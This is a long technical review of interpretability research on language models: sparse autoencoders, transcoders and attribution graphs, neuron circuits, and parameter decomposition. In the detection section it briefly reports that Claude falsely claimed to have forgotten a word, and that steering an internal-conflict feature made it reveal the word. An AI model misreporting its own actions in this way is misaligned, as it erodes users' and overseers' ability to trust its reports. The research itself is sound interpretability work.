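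Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, used those larger dimensions. They planted 16,384 features and added relationships that the simpler tests leave out:

- About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies. A feature for golden retrievers, for example, could fire only if the feature for dogs did.
- Features at the same level of a hierarchy exclude each other, as "dog" and "bird" would.
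- Random correlations make some features more likely to appear together.

The SAEs had only 4,096 entries, fewer than the number of planted features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer entries than there are features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched each entry to the closest planted feature and calculated an F1 score, which is high only if the entry fires on most of the feature's appearances and rarely at other times. The best SAE design reached about 0.88. Logistic regression, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The classifiers had the advantage of labels, which SAEs don't get, but their scores show that the features were easy to read from the data.

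Better reconstruction again didn't mean better features. The best features came from Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several nested dictionaries that must each reconstruct the data, though these SAEs reconstructed it poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose dictionary entries one at a time, had the best reconstructions but poor features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the superposition, Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well. It seems to have used accidental overlaps between directions to improve its reconstructions.

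Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that SAE designs and training limit performance, since every planted feature was a direction. This is right for their data, but real models may have additional problems. The researchers note that some concepts may not be single directions, and that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly those features are related.

### Mixing features without superposition

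SAEs can also fail when there is no superposition. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, with two active on average. One of the five was correlated with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five perfectly. They then started another SAE from the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. The dictionary entries for the other four features each absorbed part of the feature they were correlated with.

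A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reduce its reconstruction error by moving an entry away from a real feature. Suppose features A and B are perpendicular and have length 1, and that A alone, B alone and both together are equally common. The SAE has two entries but can use only one at a time. If the entries point along A and B, it reconstructs the first two cases perfectly and misses one feature in the third, for a total squared error of 1. Tilting the first entry 32 degrees towards B makes it fit A alone slightly worse but both together much better. The total error falls to 0.38, although the entry no longer represents A.

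The effect was large in a bigger test with 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were active on average. With only five entries allowed at once, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with exactly the right directions, so choosing the SAE with the lower error would have meant rejecting the correct one.

An L0 that was too high also mixed features, but it left many of them intact. Researchers could fix this by lowering L0 during training, whereas an SAE that started with too low an L0 didn't fully recover. If two features tend to exclude each other, a low L0 can put a negative amount of one into the other's entry, so an entry for French poetry might respond less when Harry Potter comes up.

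Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the value at which the entries' directions overlap least, which gave the correct L0 in their toy data. In the open-weight model Gemma-2-2B, the value chosen this way also matched the one at which SAEs were best at classifying text. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

The results on planted data show how little it takes for the method to go wrong:

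| Planted data | Superposition? | Related features? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 20 dimensions | No | Yes | All recovered at the right L0, mixed when it is slightly too low |
| 3,200 equally common features in 100 dimensions | Yes | No | TopK recovers 99.9%, three other designs almost none |
| The same, with unequal frequencies | Yes | No | TopK recovers 43%, the others 7% to 9% |
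| 16,384 features in 768 dimensions | Yes | Yes | Best F1 score about 0.88 |

### Comparisons with randomness

Real activations have no planted features to recover, so Korznikov and colleagues tested whether trained SAEs beat partly random ones. In one baseline they fixed the entries' directions at random values, and in another they did the same to the encoder weights, which determine when each entry fires. A third baseline could adjust its random directions only slightly. The main tests used Gemma-2-2B, with further tests on Llama-3-8B.

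| Measure | Trained SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability: can a language model predict from a description when an entry fires? | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing: can a single entry classify a text, for example by language or topic? | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing: can the SAE be used to change one fact about something and leave others alone? | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than they seem, because the closest matches come mainly from the third baseline, which could still learn a good deal. Its directions could move up to 37 degrees from their starting points. By moving that far, a direction can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any feature it needs to represent. Without moving, even the closest of Gemma's 73,728 uniformly random directions would typically reach only about 0.09.

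The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on two measures, explaining about 0.6 of the variance and mostly scoring around 0.6 on editing. On probing, an SAE with frozen directions matched a trained one at 0.70, but its encoder could still learn when each entry should fire, which is what probing measures. When the encoder was frozen instead, the probing score fell to 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

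Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the activations. In many settings, the features were almost as easy to describe as those from the trained models. The score was close to chance when each token got a new random input vector every time it appeared, so the test doesn't give high scores to everything.

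A random network hasn't learned any concepts, but it still receives text, in which most words are rare. It may pass this sparse structure on, so that an SAE can find a feature for each word. The results fit this explanation. Features from random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens in every layer, while features from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control on their one-layer model. They also found many single-token features, but they couldn't make sense of most of the others. Heap and colleagues found that the difference in interpretability scores shrank as models got bigger, so the check was less informative at 6.9 billion parameters than on a one-layer toy model. A high average score shows that people can describe the features, but not that the model learned them.

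### Detection and steering

Practical tests don't require knowing what the true features are. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used SAEs to try to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers that are trained directly on the model's activations and need little compute. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

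Kantamneni and Engels (2025) tested SAEs in conditions that should favour them, such as scarce or mislabelled data, but logistic regression did better on average in each. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that promising results repeatedly misled them, then disappeared once they found a strong baseline. Mueller and colleagues similarly found that SAE features were no better than neurons for locating intermediate quantities.

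These are good reasons to use a probe when someone has labelled examples of what they want to detect, but they don't show that the SAE's features are imaginary. Classifiers trained on labels beat SAEs even on the planted data in *SynthSAEBench*, where every feature is real.

Defenders can also point out that a probe finds only what someone thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, which it can't do, and it claimed to have done so. They noticed that a feature for internal conflict, which they hadn't expected to matter, was active just before the reply. When they forced this feature to twice its usual maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. For a few cases, they also built probes from the same handful of examples they had used to find the features, and in most of them the probes failed to steer Claude as intended. But a probe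 usually needs more examples than that, and Templeton and colleagues don't claim that features would keep this advantage in practice.

Kantamneni and Engels list three other successes: removing bias from classifiers, finding misaligned features in a model that had learned people's preferences, and stopping a model from writing regular expressions when labelled data was scarce. Each is a detailed study of a single example, and the strength of the baselines varies. For steering in general, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a comparison in which prompting and a simple difference between average activations both worked better than SAEs.

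Chanin's own results give SAE defenders a stronger argument, that many of the tests are poor. He audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests, partly by using planted features to build a perfect SAE. On one test, which measures how well an SAE can remove a bias from a classifier, the perfect SAE scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. Scores on another, which checks whether removing entries damages one classifier but spares related ones, barely correlated with how well an SAE had recovered the planted directions. At some settings, scores on both tests fell during training. Only 7 of 34 measures could reliably tell similar SAEs apart, and four of those measured only reconstruction.

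Poor tests could hide real differences between trained and random SAEs, but they could also make SAEs look better than they are. Chanin couldn't check the interpretability and editing tests against planted features, because one needs natural text and the other needs a real language model. The most reliable test of features was a version of probing based on work by Kantamneni and Engels, who found that SAEs did worse than logistic regression. So better measurement might help researchers build better SAEs, but it hasn't yet overturned the negative results on detection.

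Chanin also cites a finding that only about 30% of features reappear when researchers retrain the same SAE from a different random start. The Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues found in two models may therefore be more stable than most.

### Which failures involve entanglement?

The failures of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on planted data can't come from functions sharing parts, because the data is a collection of vectors with no network computing anything from them. SAEs miss rare features even when all features are independent, and they mix correlated features even when those features are perpendicular. SAEs trained on a perfectly modular language model could fail in both ways, so poor SAE results are weak evidence that a model is entangled.

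Finding the right features wouldn't show that a model is modular either, because two functions can share a cleanly isolated feature just as they can share the "John" neuron.

Templeton and colleagues think a large model may build a feature gradually over several layers, with no layer containing all of it, which can't happen in a single-layer toy model. They studied the residual stream partly for this reason, since it adds up the contributions of all earlier layers. But later layers may add more of the feature, and an SAE in the middle of the model can't capture those parts. They expect this to be a particular problem for transcoders, which are trained to reproduce what an MLP layer computes.

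## How much of a language model's computation do substitute models explain?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) describe the activations in one place, but not how the model gets from there to the next layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that this step is hard to trace because an SAE feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing one feature's effect on another means accounting for all of them. They instead use transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input using a wider layer in which few units are active. Replacing every MLP with a transcoder gives a substitute model whose parts are easier to follow.

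### Building and testing a substitute

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, turned this idea into a method for tracing how a model arrives at one particular next token. It has six steps:

1. Train a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training minimises the error in those outputs plus a penalty for active features.
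2. Run the original model on a prompt and freeze its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Freeze the factors that rescale the residual stream too.
3. Add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, so that the substitute matches the model exactly on this prompt.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the answer. The result is an *attribution graph*.
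5. Prune the graph. The default settings remove about nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour.
6. Change some of the features in the original model, and check whether its other features and its answer change as the graph predicts.

Freezing makes step 4 simple because it makes everything between two features linear. A contribution is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight, and the contributions add up to the later feature's input. For example, if a Texas feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it contributes 1.2. If another feature contributes 0.6 and an error term contributes 0.2, the total is 2.0, and the Texas feature accounts for 60% of it.

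The error terms guarantee the exact match in step 3, so the match isn't evidence that the substitute is accurate. If one number in an MLP's output is 10 and the transcoder predicts 8, the error term adds the missing 2. Nobody can interpret that 2, and it stays the same when a researcher changes an earlier feature, even if the real MLP would respond differently.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

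Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". They sorted the features in the graph into groups by hand. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly.

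They then tested these groups in Haiku itself by pushing features to negative values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and Haiku answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the features for the word "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital but left the Texas features largely unchanged. On this one prompt, the two steps come close to a double dissociation. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

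Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat this experiment as the best available standard for checking an explanation. Haiku itself produces the answer, so a substitute that misrepresented Haiku's computation would tend to predict effects that don't occur. But they add that the check is only partly independent, because the features the researchers changed belong to the substitute. The tests are also coarse, since Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once, tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect.

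### How much the graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for roughly a quarter of prompts, and their published examples come from that quarter. Even in those examples, the explanations capture only a small fraction of what Haiku does. Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring models' internals, reports that other groups have since built such graphs for small open-weight models and reproduced many of the findings.

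Most of the systematic measurements come from an 18-layer research model. Its largest substitute, run without error terms or frozen attention, predicted the same next token as the model on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text. Haiku's substitute was larger but less accurate.

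| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Average reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

These errors compound over several steps. In one example graph from the research model, features supplied 80% of the input to the important nodes, but paths made only of features carried 61% of the total influence on the answer. The rest began at error terms. If features supply 80% of the input at each step, paths made only of features carry 64% of the influence over two steps and 41% over four. Cross-layer transcoders help by shortening the paths. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

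The substitute model also predicted an intervention's effects less accurately in layers further from the intervention. One layer later, its response pointed in much the same direction as the language model's (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably after that.

Ameisen and colleagues describe several kinds of failure:

- The graphs don't explain attention. For "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier, and misses how the model knew to look there.
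- Error terms sometimes hide everything of interest. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.
- The graphs leave out inactive features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which familiar names suppress. Explaining a made-up answer requires knowing why those features were off.
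- Features can be too narrow. No single feature was active on all twelve of the prompts that Haiku completed with "during", so the researchers had to group features by hand.
- A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

The "Aunt Sally" failure is a step backwards, because researchers had already explained induction in two-layer toy transformers by studying attention directly. The malware failure is the most worrying for safety audits, because auditors need to understand unusual inputs, and a transcoder trained on typical text is likely to be least accurate on those.

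### A test against a known mechanism

Substitute models can be checked more directly on a behaviour that people have already worked out by hand. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found how GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a plausible later year. Certain MLP neurons promote two-digit numbers above the starting year and suppress those below it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes an attempt to find this mechanism with a cross-layer transcoder of about 590,000 features, which reached 59% token accuracy.

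Goodfire built a graph for the 1711 prompt, selected the most influential features, and measured how each one affected every possible answer for every starting year. The features were clearly relevant, and several were most active just before the larger numbers in a sequence. But they divided the task differently from the neurons. The feature that contributed most to the answer 18 promoted large numbers, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even after 1790. One feature affected the answer only for starting years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11. Others favoured even numbers or multiples of 5, and a fairly influential one favoured small numbers, although the task requires large ones.

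The method therefore found the right kind of feature but not a clean version of the known mechanism. The experimental design may explain part of the difference, since Hanna and colleagues combined results from many prompts and Goodfire chose its features using one. A search based on 1711 will find features that work only near 11. Goodfire also measured each feature's direct effect separately, but many narrow features could together implement a general comparison.

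### Why matching outputs isn't enough

A transcoder could reproduce a layer's outputs without computing them in the same way, just as two sorting programs can return the same list by different methods. Olah (2025) makes this comparison in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. The toy network calculates the absolute value of each number in a list, using two ReLU neurons per number. A transcoder trained on random inputs recovered these neurons almost exactly.

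Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with a 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detected this input and produced the whole output by itself. This lowers the sparsity penalty because one active feature replaces three, but the original network has no such feature.

A simplified version shows why the difference matters. Suppose the extra feature adds up the first three inputs, subtracts 2 and writes the result in all three positions.

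| First three inputs | Network's output | Extra feature's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1.1, 1, 1 | 1.1, 1, 1 | 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 |

The transcoder and the layer agree perfectly on the repeated input but respond differently to a small change in it. Olah therefore suggests also training transcoders to match the layer's *Jacobian*, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. This removed the memorising feature in the toy example. Olah calls the work very preliminary, but repeated input caused the problem, and real text contains many repeated passages, such as software licences.

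Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps in a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this on a Boolean toy network with a known multi-step circuit. The transcoder replaced the chain of steps with several direct links from the input, which gave the right outputs but hid the intermediate step. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use favors such shortcuts. It depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining all of a feature's output vectors. If a feature writes to four layers with strength 1 in each, that length is 2, while the separate lengths add up to 4. Writing to an extra layer can therefore add less to the penalty than activating a new feature there.

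Ameisen and colleagues found a possible example of a graph omitting intermediate steps in a language model. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph did not. So a graph without intermediate steps is only weak evidence that the model has none. When a graph does contain an intermediate step and an intervention confirms it, as with Texas, there is good reason to believe the step exists.

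### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers usually build a substitute because they find the model's own neurons too hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoders with neurons, which they selected by setting all activations below a threshold to zero. The neurons did worse on every measure, but Arora and colleagues point out that this comparison doesn't test what happens when researchers trace a circuit through the neurons themselves.

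In January 2026, Arora and colleagues reported a test of circuits in the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose verbs that agreed with their subjects, such as "are" after "The parents". For each of four sentence types, they ranked the model's units using 300 pairs of sentences, then tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs, replacing everything outside it with its average activity. They also checked that removing the circuit destroyed the behaviour.

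Two changes made neurons competitive with SAE features. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, whose axes have no special status. Measuring at the neurons instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, though still somewhat larger than those made of SAE features. A better attribution method, RelP, removed the remaining difference in size. It treats each nonlinearity as linear around the current input and needs one backward pass instead of the previous method's ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests.

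This is consistent with inneratom-ai's finding that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token to predict general text. In the verb test, average activity supplies everything the sentences have in common. The 200 neurons carry the difference between singular and plural, but the model needs many others to produce a verb at all.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their method found 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched the ones in Haiku, and scaling the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting one neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. The match between the groups is less surprising because the researchers chose the 23 neurons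 by hand and knew which groups to look for. But the interventions worked, and the method didn't require training a substitute model.

### Neurons in disguise

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, suggest why neurons and transcoders can give such similar circuits. They examined 13 open-source, single-layer transcoders from dense models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They call a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if the directions it reads and writes both closely match those of the same neuron, usually with a cosine similarity threshold of 0.6 or 0.7. They counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

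In the late layers of Gemma 3, neuron features made up 5.9% of the dictionary for the smallest model and 37.1% for the largest. They fire much more often than other features, so they accounted for 57.9% of feature activations in the smallest model and 82.8% in the largest. They were rare in early layers. Their share also depends on how researchers train the transcoder. In the TopK transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained themselves, on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features accounted for only 13% to 25% of activations.

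Some of these features are important for addition. Transcoders for Llama-3.1-8B contain features that closely copy the 28 arithmetic neurons Feucht and colleagues found. Removing the contributions of these features cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of TopK transcoders from different random starting points and counted the features that appeared in both.

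| Dictionary size | Recurring features | Recurring features that match a neuron | Share of activations from recurring features that don't match a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 6.3% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 4.6% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 3.2% |

They conclude that most recurring features are neuron features, although slightly fewer than half are in the largest dictionary. The number of recurring features that don't match a neuron grew from 2,200 to 11,500, so transcoders do find reproducible features beyond the neurons. But these features account for a small and falling share of the activity.

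### Good reconstruction, poor replacement

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that the substitute that best reproduces a layer's output doesn't always best preserve the model's predictions. In Gemma 3 4B, they kept only the most active neurons and applied a trained linear correction to the layer's output. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, even though the neurons reproduced the layer's output much less accurately. Without the correction, the neurons did badly on both measures, so their poor results in 2025 may be partly due to how researchers tested them.

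The two measures can diverge because later layers don't use every part of an output equally. Suppose a layer outputs (3, 4) and later layers use only the first number. A substitute that outputs (3, 0) has a squared error of 16 but leaves the prediction unchanged, while one that outputs (1, 4) has a squared error of only 4 but changes the prediction.

The neurons have an advantage in this comparison over transcoders trained only to reconstruct, because the researchers trained the correction partly on how well it preserved the predictions. In a separate test on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the real layer's. The neuron features alone scored just as high, while the other features reached only about 0.05. This test also somewhat favours neurons, since the layer's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from single neurons. Olah warns that superposition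 would blur the Jacobian, so even a good transcoder shouldn't match it perfectly.

Transcoders still have advantages. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases, using 1,500 examples. The best transcoder feature fired most strongly on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while neurons almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several meanings were active, and the transcoder combined neurons into a cleaner feature for the colour. At practical sizes, transcoders from one major collection also left less of the influence in attribution graphs unexplained.

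### Which failures come from the substitute?

If neurons work about as well as trained features, some failures in tracing language models come from the substitute model rather than the language model. Comparing the failures Ameisen and colleagues list with the neuron circuits helps to show which ones the substitute causes.

| Problem | Does it remain when researchers trace neurons? |
|---|---|
| Uninterpretable error terms | No, if the graph keeps all the neurons |
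| Features the model doesn't have | No, though the linear approximation can still misjudge a neuron's contribution |
| Unexplained attention patterns | Yes, because RelP also freezes attention |
| Missing inactive units | Yes, because the graph keeps only units with large contributions |
| Too many units to understand | Yes |
| Units at the wrong level of detail | Yes, but neurons tend to be too broad where transcoder features are too narrow |

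The scrambled malware request is the clearest case of the substitute causing a failure, because error terms hid the computation. Both methods would fail on the "Aunt Sally" prompt. Nobody has yet run neuron tracing on the Haiku prompts that gave the one-quarter success rate, so we don't know how many of the failed prompts it would explain.

The evidence for neurons is also narrower than the evidence for transcoders. Arora and colleagues worked mainly on a model with 8 billion parameters. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied dense models and almost exclusively single-layer transcoders, but many of the largest open-weight models are mixtures of experts. Neuron circuits also don't establish whether a model is modular, because the 200 neurons that determine whether a verb is singular or plural may do many other things on other text.

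## Can a language model's weights be split into mechanisms?

Researchers who use SAEs and transcoders train new parts and then have to check that these match something in the model. They can avoid this by describing the model's own computation differently, either by changing the coordinates of its activations or by writing its weights as a sum of simpler pieces. Researchers tried both approaches on toy networks before moving to language models.

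### Changing the coordinates

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models look entangled only because people examine them along the wrong axes. They assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions. If so, a change of coordinates could give each feature its own axis, as it does for the two features rotated by 45 degrees.

Their method starts at the last layer and works backwards, changing each layer's coordinates in two steps:

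1. Find the main directions in which the activations vary, using a standard technique called principal component analysis (PCA). Drop the directions with almost no variation and rescale the others so that they all vary equally.
2. Measure how much each direction affects the next layer. Line the axes up with the directions that affect it most, and drop those with no effect.

Suppose a layer has three neurons that hold (*a* + *b*)/√2, (*a* − *b*)/√2 and *c*, and the next layer computes 3*a* and *b*. Each result depends on both of the first two neurons, so there are four connections. After the second step, one axis carries *a* and another carries *b*, so only two connections remain. However much *c* varies, it disappears because the next layer doesn't use it.

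Bushnaq and colleagues then drew a graph of how strongly each new feature affects the features in the next layer, and used a clustering algorithm to look for modules. They compared the results with those from PCA alone.

The clearest graph came from a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113, a task such networks usually solve with the Clock algorithm. The graph's modules mostly separated the frequencies, but this network was the simplest of five trained from different starting weights, and the researchers had adjusted the clustering for it. The modules were less clear in the other four. Across all five, the method was better than PCA at leaving out irrelevant directions, but its features were no more likely than PCA's to follow a single frequency.

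The results were more consistent on five small MLPs trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. In the network examined most closely, 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. The method also found one direction per layer that distinguished animals from vehicles, whereas PCA had spread this distinction over several directions. When the researchers set this direction to its average value for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, as expected if the direction represents that distinction.

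The method didn't work well on GPT-2 small or TinyStories-1M, a million-parameter model trained on children's stories. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but the rest weren't particularly interpretable. The researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the connections without raising the loss by more than 0.1, but PCA did almost as well. They found no evidence of modules. On TinyStories-1M, the new coordinates consistently gave sparser connections than PCA, but the researchers judged that even a similar gain on GPT-2 small wouldn't make a detailed analysis possible.

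Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the method can't be applied to large language models in its current form. They suspect that its assumption about the number of features was wrong, in which case no change of coordinates could separate them all. The failure is therefore evidence against the simplest kind of hidden structure, in which a change of coordinates would separate every feature. It is weaker evidence against modules, because a module can contain features in superposition.

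### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition allows for more features than dimensions. In its current form, it looks for pieces of the weights with four properties:

- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- The network needs only a few of them on any one input.
- On that input, anyone can remove the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

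The simplest possible piece of a weight matrix is the product of two lists of numbers, U and V, called a *rank-one* matrix. Writing Vᵀ for V laid out as a row, the whole matrix is

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how much of the direction V is in the input and writes that much of the direction U to the output. In the toy model of superposition, we know what the pieces should be. For the pentagon, W has five columns, each an arrow for one feature. When only feature 2 is active, the network uses only the second column, so each column should be its own piece. The piece for feature 2 reads the second input and writes a multiple of the second arrow. Standard ways of factoring a matrix can't find these five pieces, because they give at most two pieces for a matrix with two rows, like W.

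*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., January 2025) introduced the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). On each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each piece of the weights matters, then trains the most important pieces to reproduce the network's output without the others. A penalty encourages each piece to involve few directions and few layers.

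APD recovered the directions of the five arrows almost exactly (an average cosine similarity of 0.998), but made them about 11% too short. It also split networks that compute 100 functions with 50 neurons into one piece per function. This still worked when the neurons were divided between two layers, although more pieces then handled two functions instead of one.

The method was fragile, however. Someone had to choose how many pieces to keep, and a poor choice gave the wrong pieces. Nobody knows the right number for a language model. Gradients can also be a poor measure of importance. And each piece was as large as the whole network, so splitting a network with 28 million weights into 10,000 pieces would require storing 280 billion numbers.

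### Random removal

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) addressed all three problems with a method called SPD. It uses rank-one pieces from the start, so each piece of a 768 by 3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. It also replaces the gradients and the fixed number of pieces with small networks that predict, on a scale from 0 to 1, how important each piece is for the current input.

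If the prediction for a piece is 0.2, SPD multiplies the piece by a random number between 0.2 and 1. If the prediction is 1, the piece is unchanged. Training then requires the output to stay the same, while a penalty pushes every prediction towards zero. A prediction should therefore stay high only if weakening the piece would change the output.

SPD recovered the pentagon's five arrows with the right directions and nearly the right lengths. It also passed a test that APD had failed, in which the researchers inserted a middle layer that copied its two inputs. SPD found the five arrows, plus two pieces for the copying layer, both active on every input. A transcoder could keep dividing such a layer into narrower features, but SPD's pieces must add up to the original weights, which limits how finely it can split the layer.

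The network with 50 neurons and 100 functions was harder to judge. APD had split both its input weights and its output weights into one piece per function. SPD split the input weights the same way, but it found 50 pieces in the output weights that all worked together, so they amounted to a single large piece. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that SPD is right and that APD went wrong because of a poorly chosen setting. SPD matched the original computation more closely, which supports them. But they say they were originally unsure what the correct pieces of the output weights were, so they settled on an answer partly by using the method they were testing. SPD also produced roughly one output piece per function when its penalty was too strong, although the network's output was then less accurate.

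### Is the 50-neuron network really using superposition?

Researchers also disagree about how this network works. It receives 100 inputs, few of them active at once, and has to return *x* + ReLU(*x*) for each. The trained network uses several neurons for each function and each neuron for several functions. This works better than the obvious solution for a network with 50 neurons, which is to compute the first 50 functions perfectly and ignore the others. Braun and colleagues wanted an example of a network that performs more computations than it has neurons, as they think language models may.

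They called this *compressed computation* because they doubted it was the same as computing in superposition. Superposition depends on sparsity, and they suspected that their network's solution depended on it less than it should. Their experiments were more complicated than expected and didn't settle the question. In 2025, Bhagat and colleagues published a critique about how the network may be doing the task.

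The network stores its 100 inputs as fixed random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Two directions typically overlap by about 0.03, so every active input leaks slightly into the other outputs. Braun and colleagues chose such a wide space because the network beat the obvious solution there, whereas smaller spaces had more leakage and worse performance. The network's advantage therefore depends on both how it stores its inputs and how its neurons compute.

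APD and SPD separated functions that share neurons, whether or not the network computes in superposition. This is useful evidence that the methods may work on entangled models. But if the network doesn't compute in superposition, the result doesn't show that they would work on a language model that does. The pentagon model doesn't show this either, because it stores features without computing anything new from them.

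### Removing the worst combination

Removing pieces at random can miss those that cancel each other out. Suppose that on some input, 50 supposedly unneeded pieces each raise an answer's score by 0.1 and another 50 each lower it by 0.1, so their combined effect is zero.

| What happens to the 100 pieces | Change in the score |
|---|---|
| All removed together | 0 |
| Each multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1 | Typically about 0.3 |
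| Only the 50 negative ones removed | 5 |

SPD would almost never try the last combination by chance, so Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues added an adversary to the method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (April 2026), calling the result adVersarial Parameter Decomposition, or VPD. The adversary uses gradients to search for whichever removal of unneeded pieces changes the output most, and training then reduces that change.

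The strict test also rules out decompositions that are only lookup tables. Such a decomposition has a separate piece for every training example, which reproduces the correct output by itself, and a final piece that makes the total equal the original weights. It doesn't explain how the network works, but it would pass a test that removed every piece except the one for the current example. It fails when some of the other pieces stay in place, because they interfere with the output.

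VPD also has a new penalty on pieces that are needed often, to encourage it to split any rank-one piece that does two jobs. The researchers saw signs of such pieces in some decompositions, where a piece did one thing when the activity along V was strongly positive and something unrelated when it was strongly negative. Cammarata found the same pattern in some neurons, but handled it by counting their two signs separately.

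### A small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and used VPD to decompose all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices. VPD could use up to 38,912 pieces but used only about 10,000, with an average of 205 needed per token. Allowing between half and four times as many pieces hardly changed the number it used. By contrast, the number of features in transcoders grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. This is good evidence that the strict test prevents VPD from producing ever narrower pieces.

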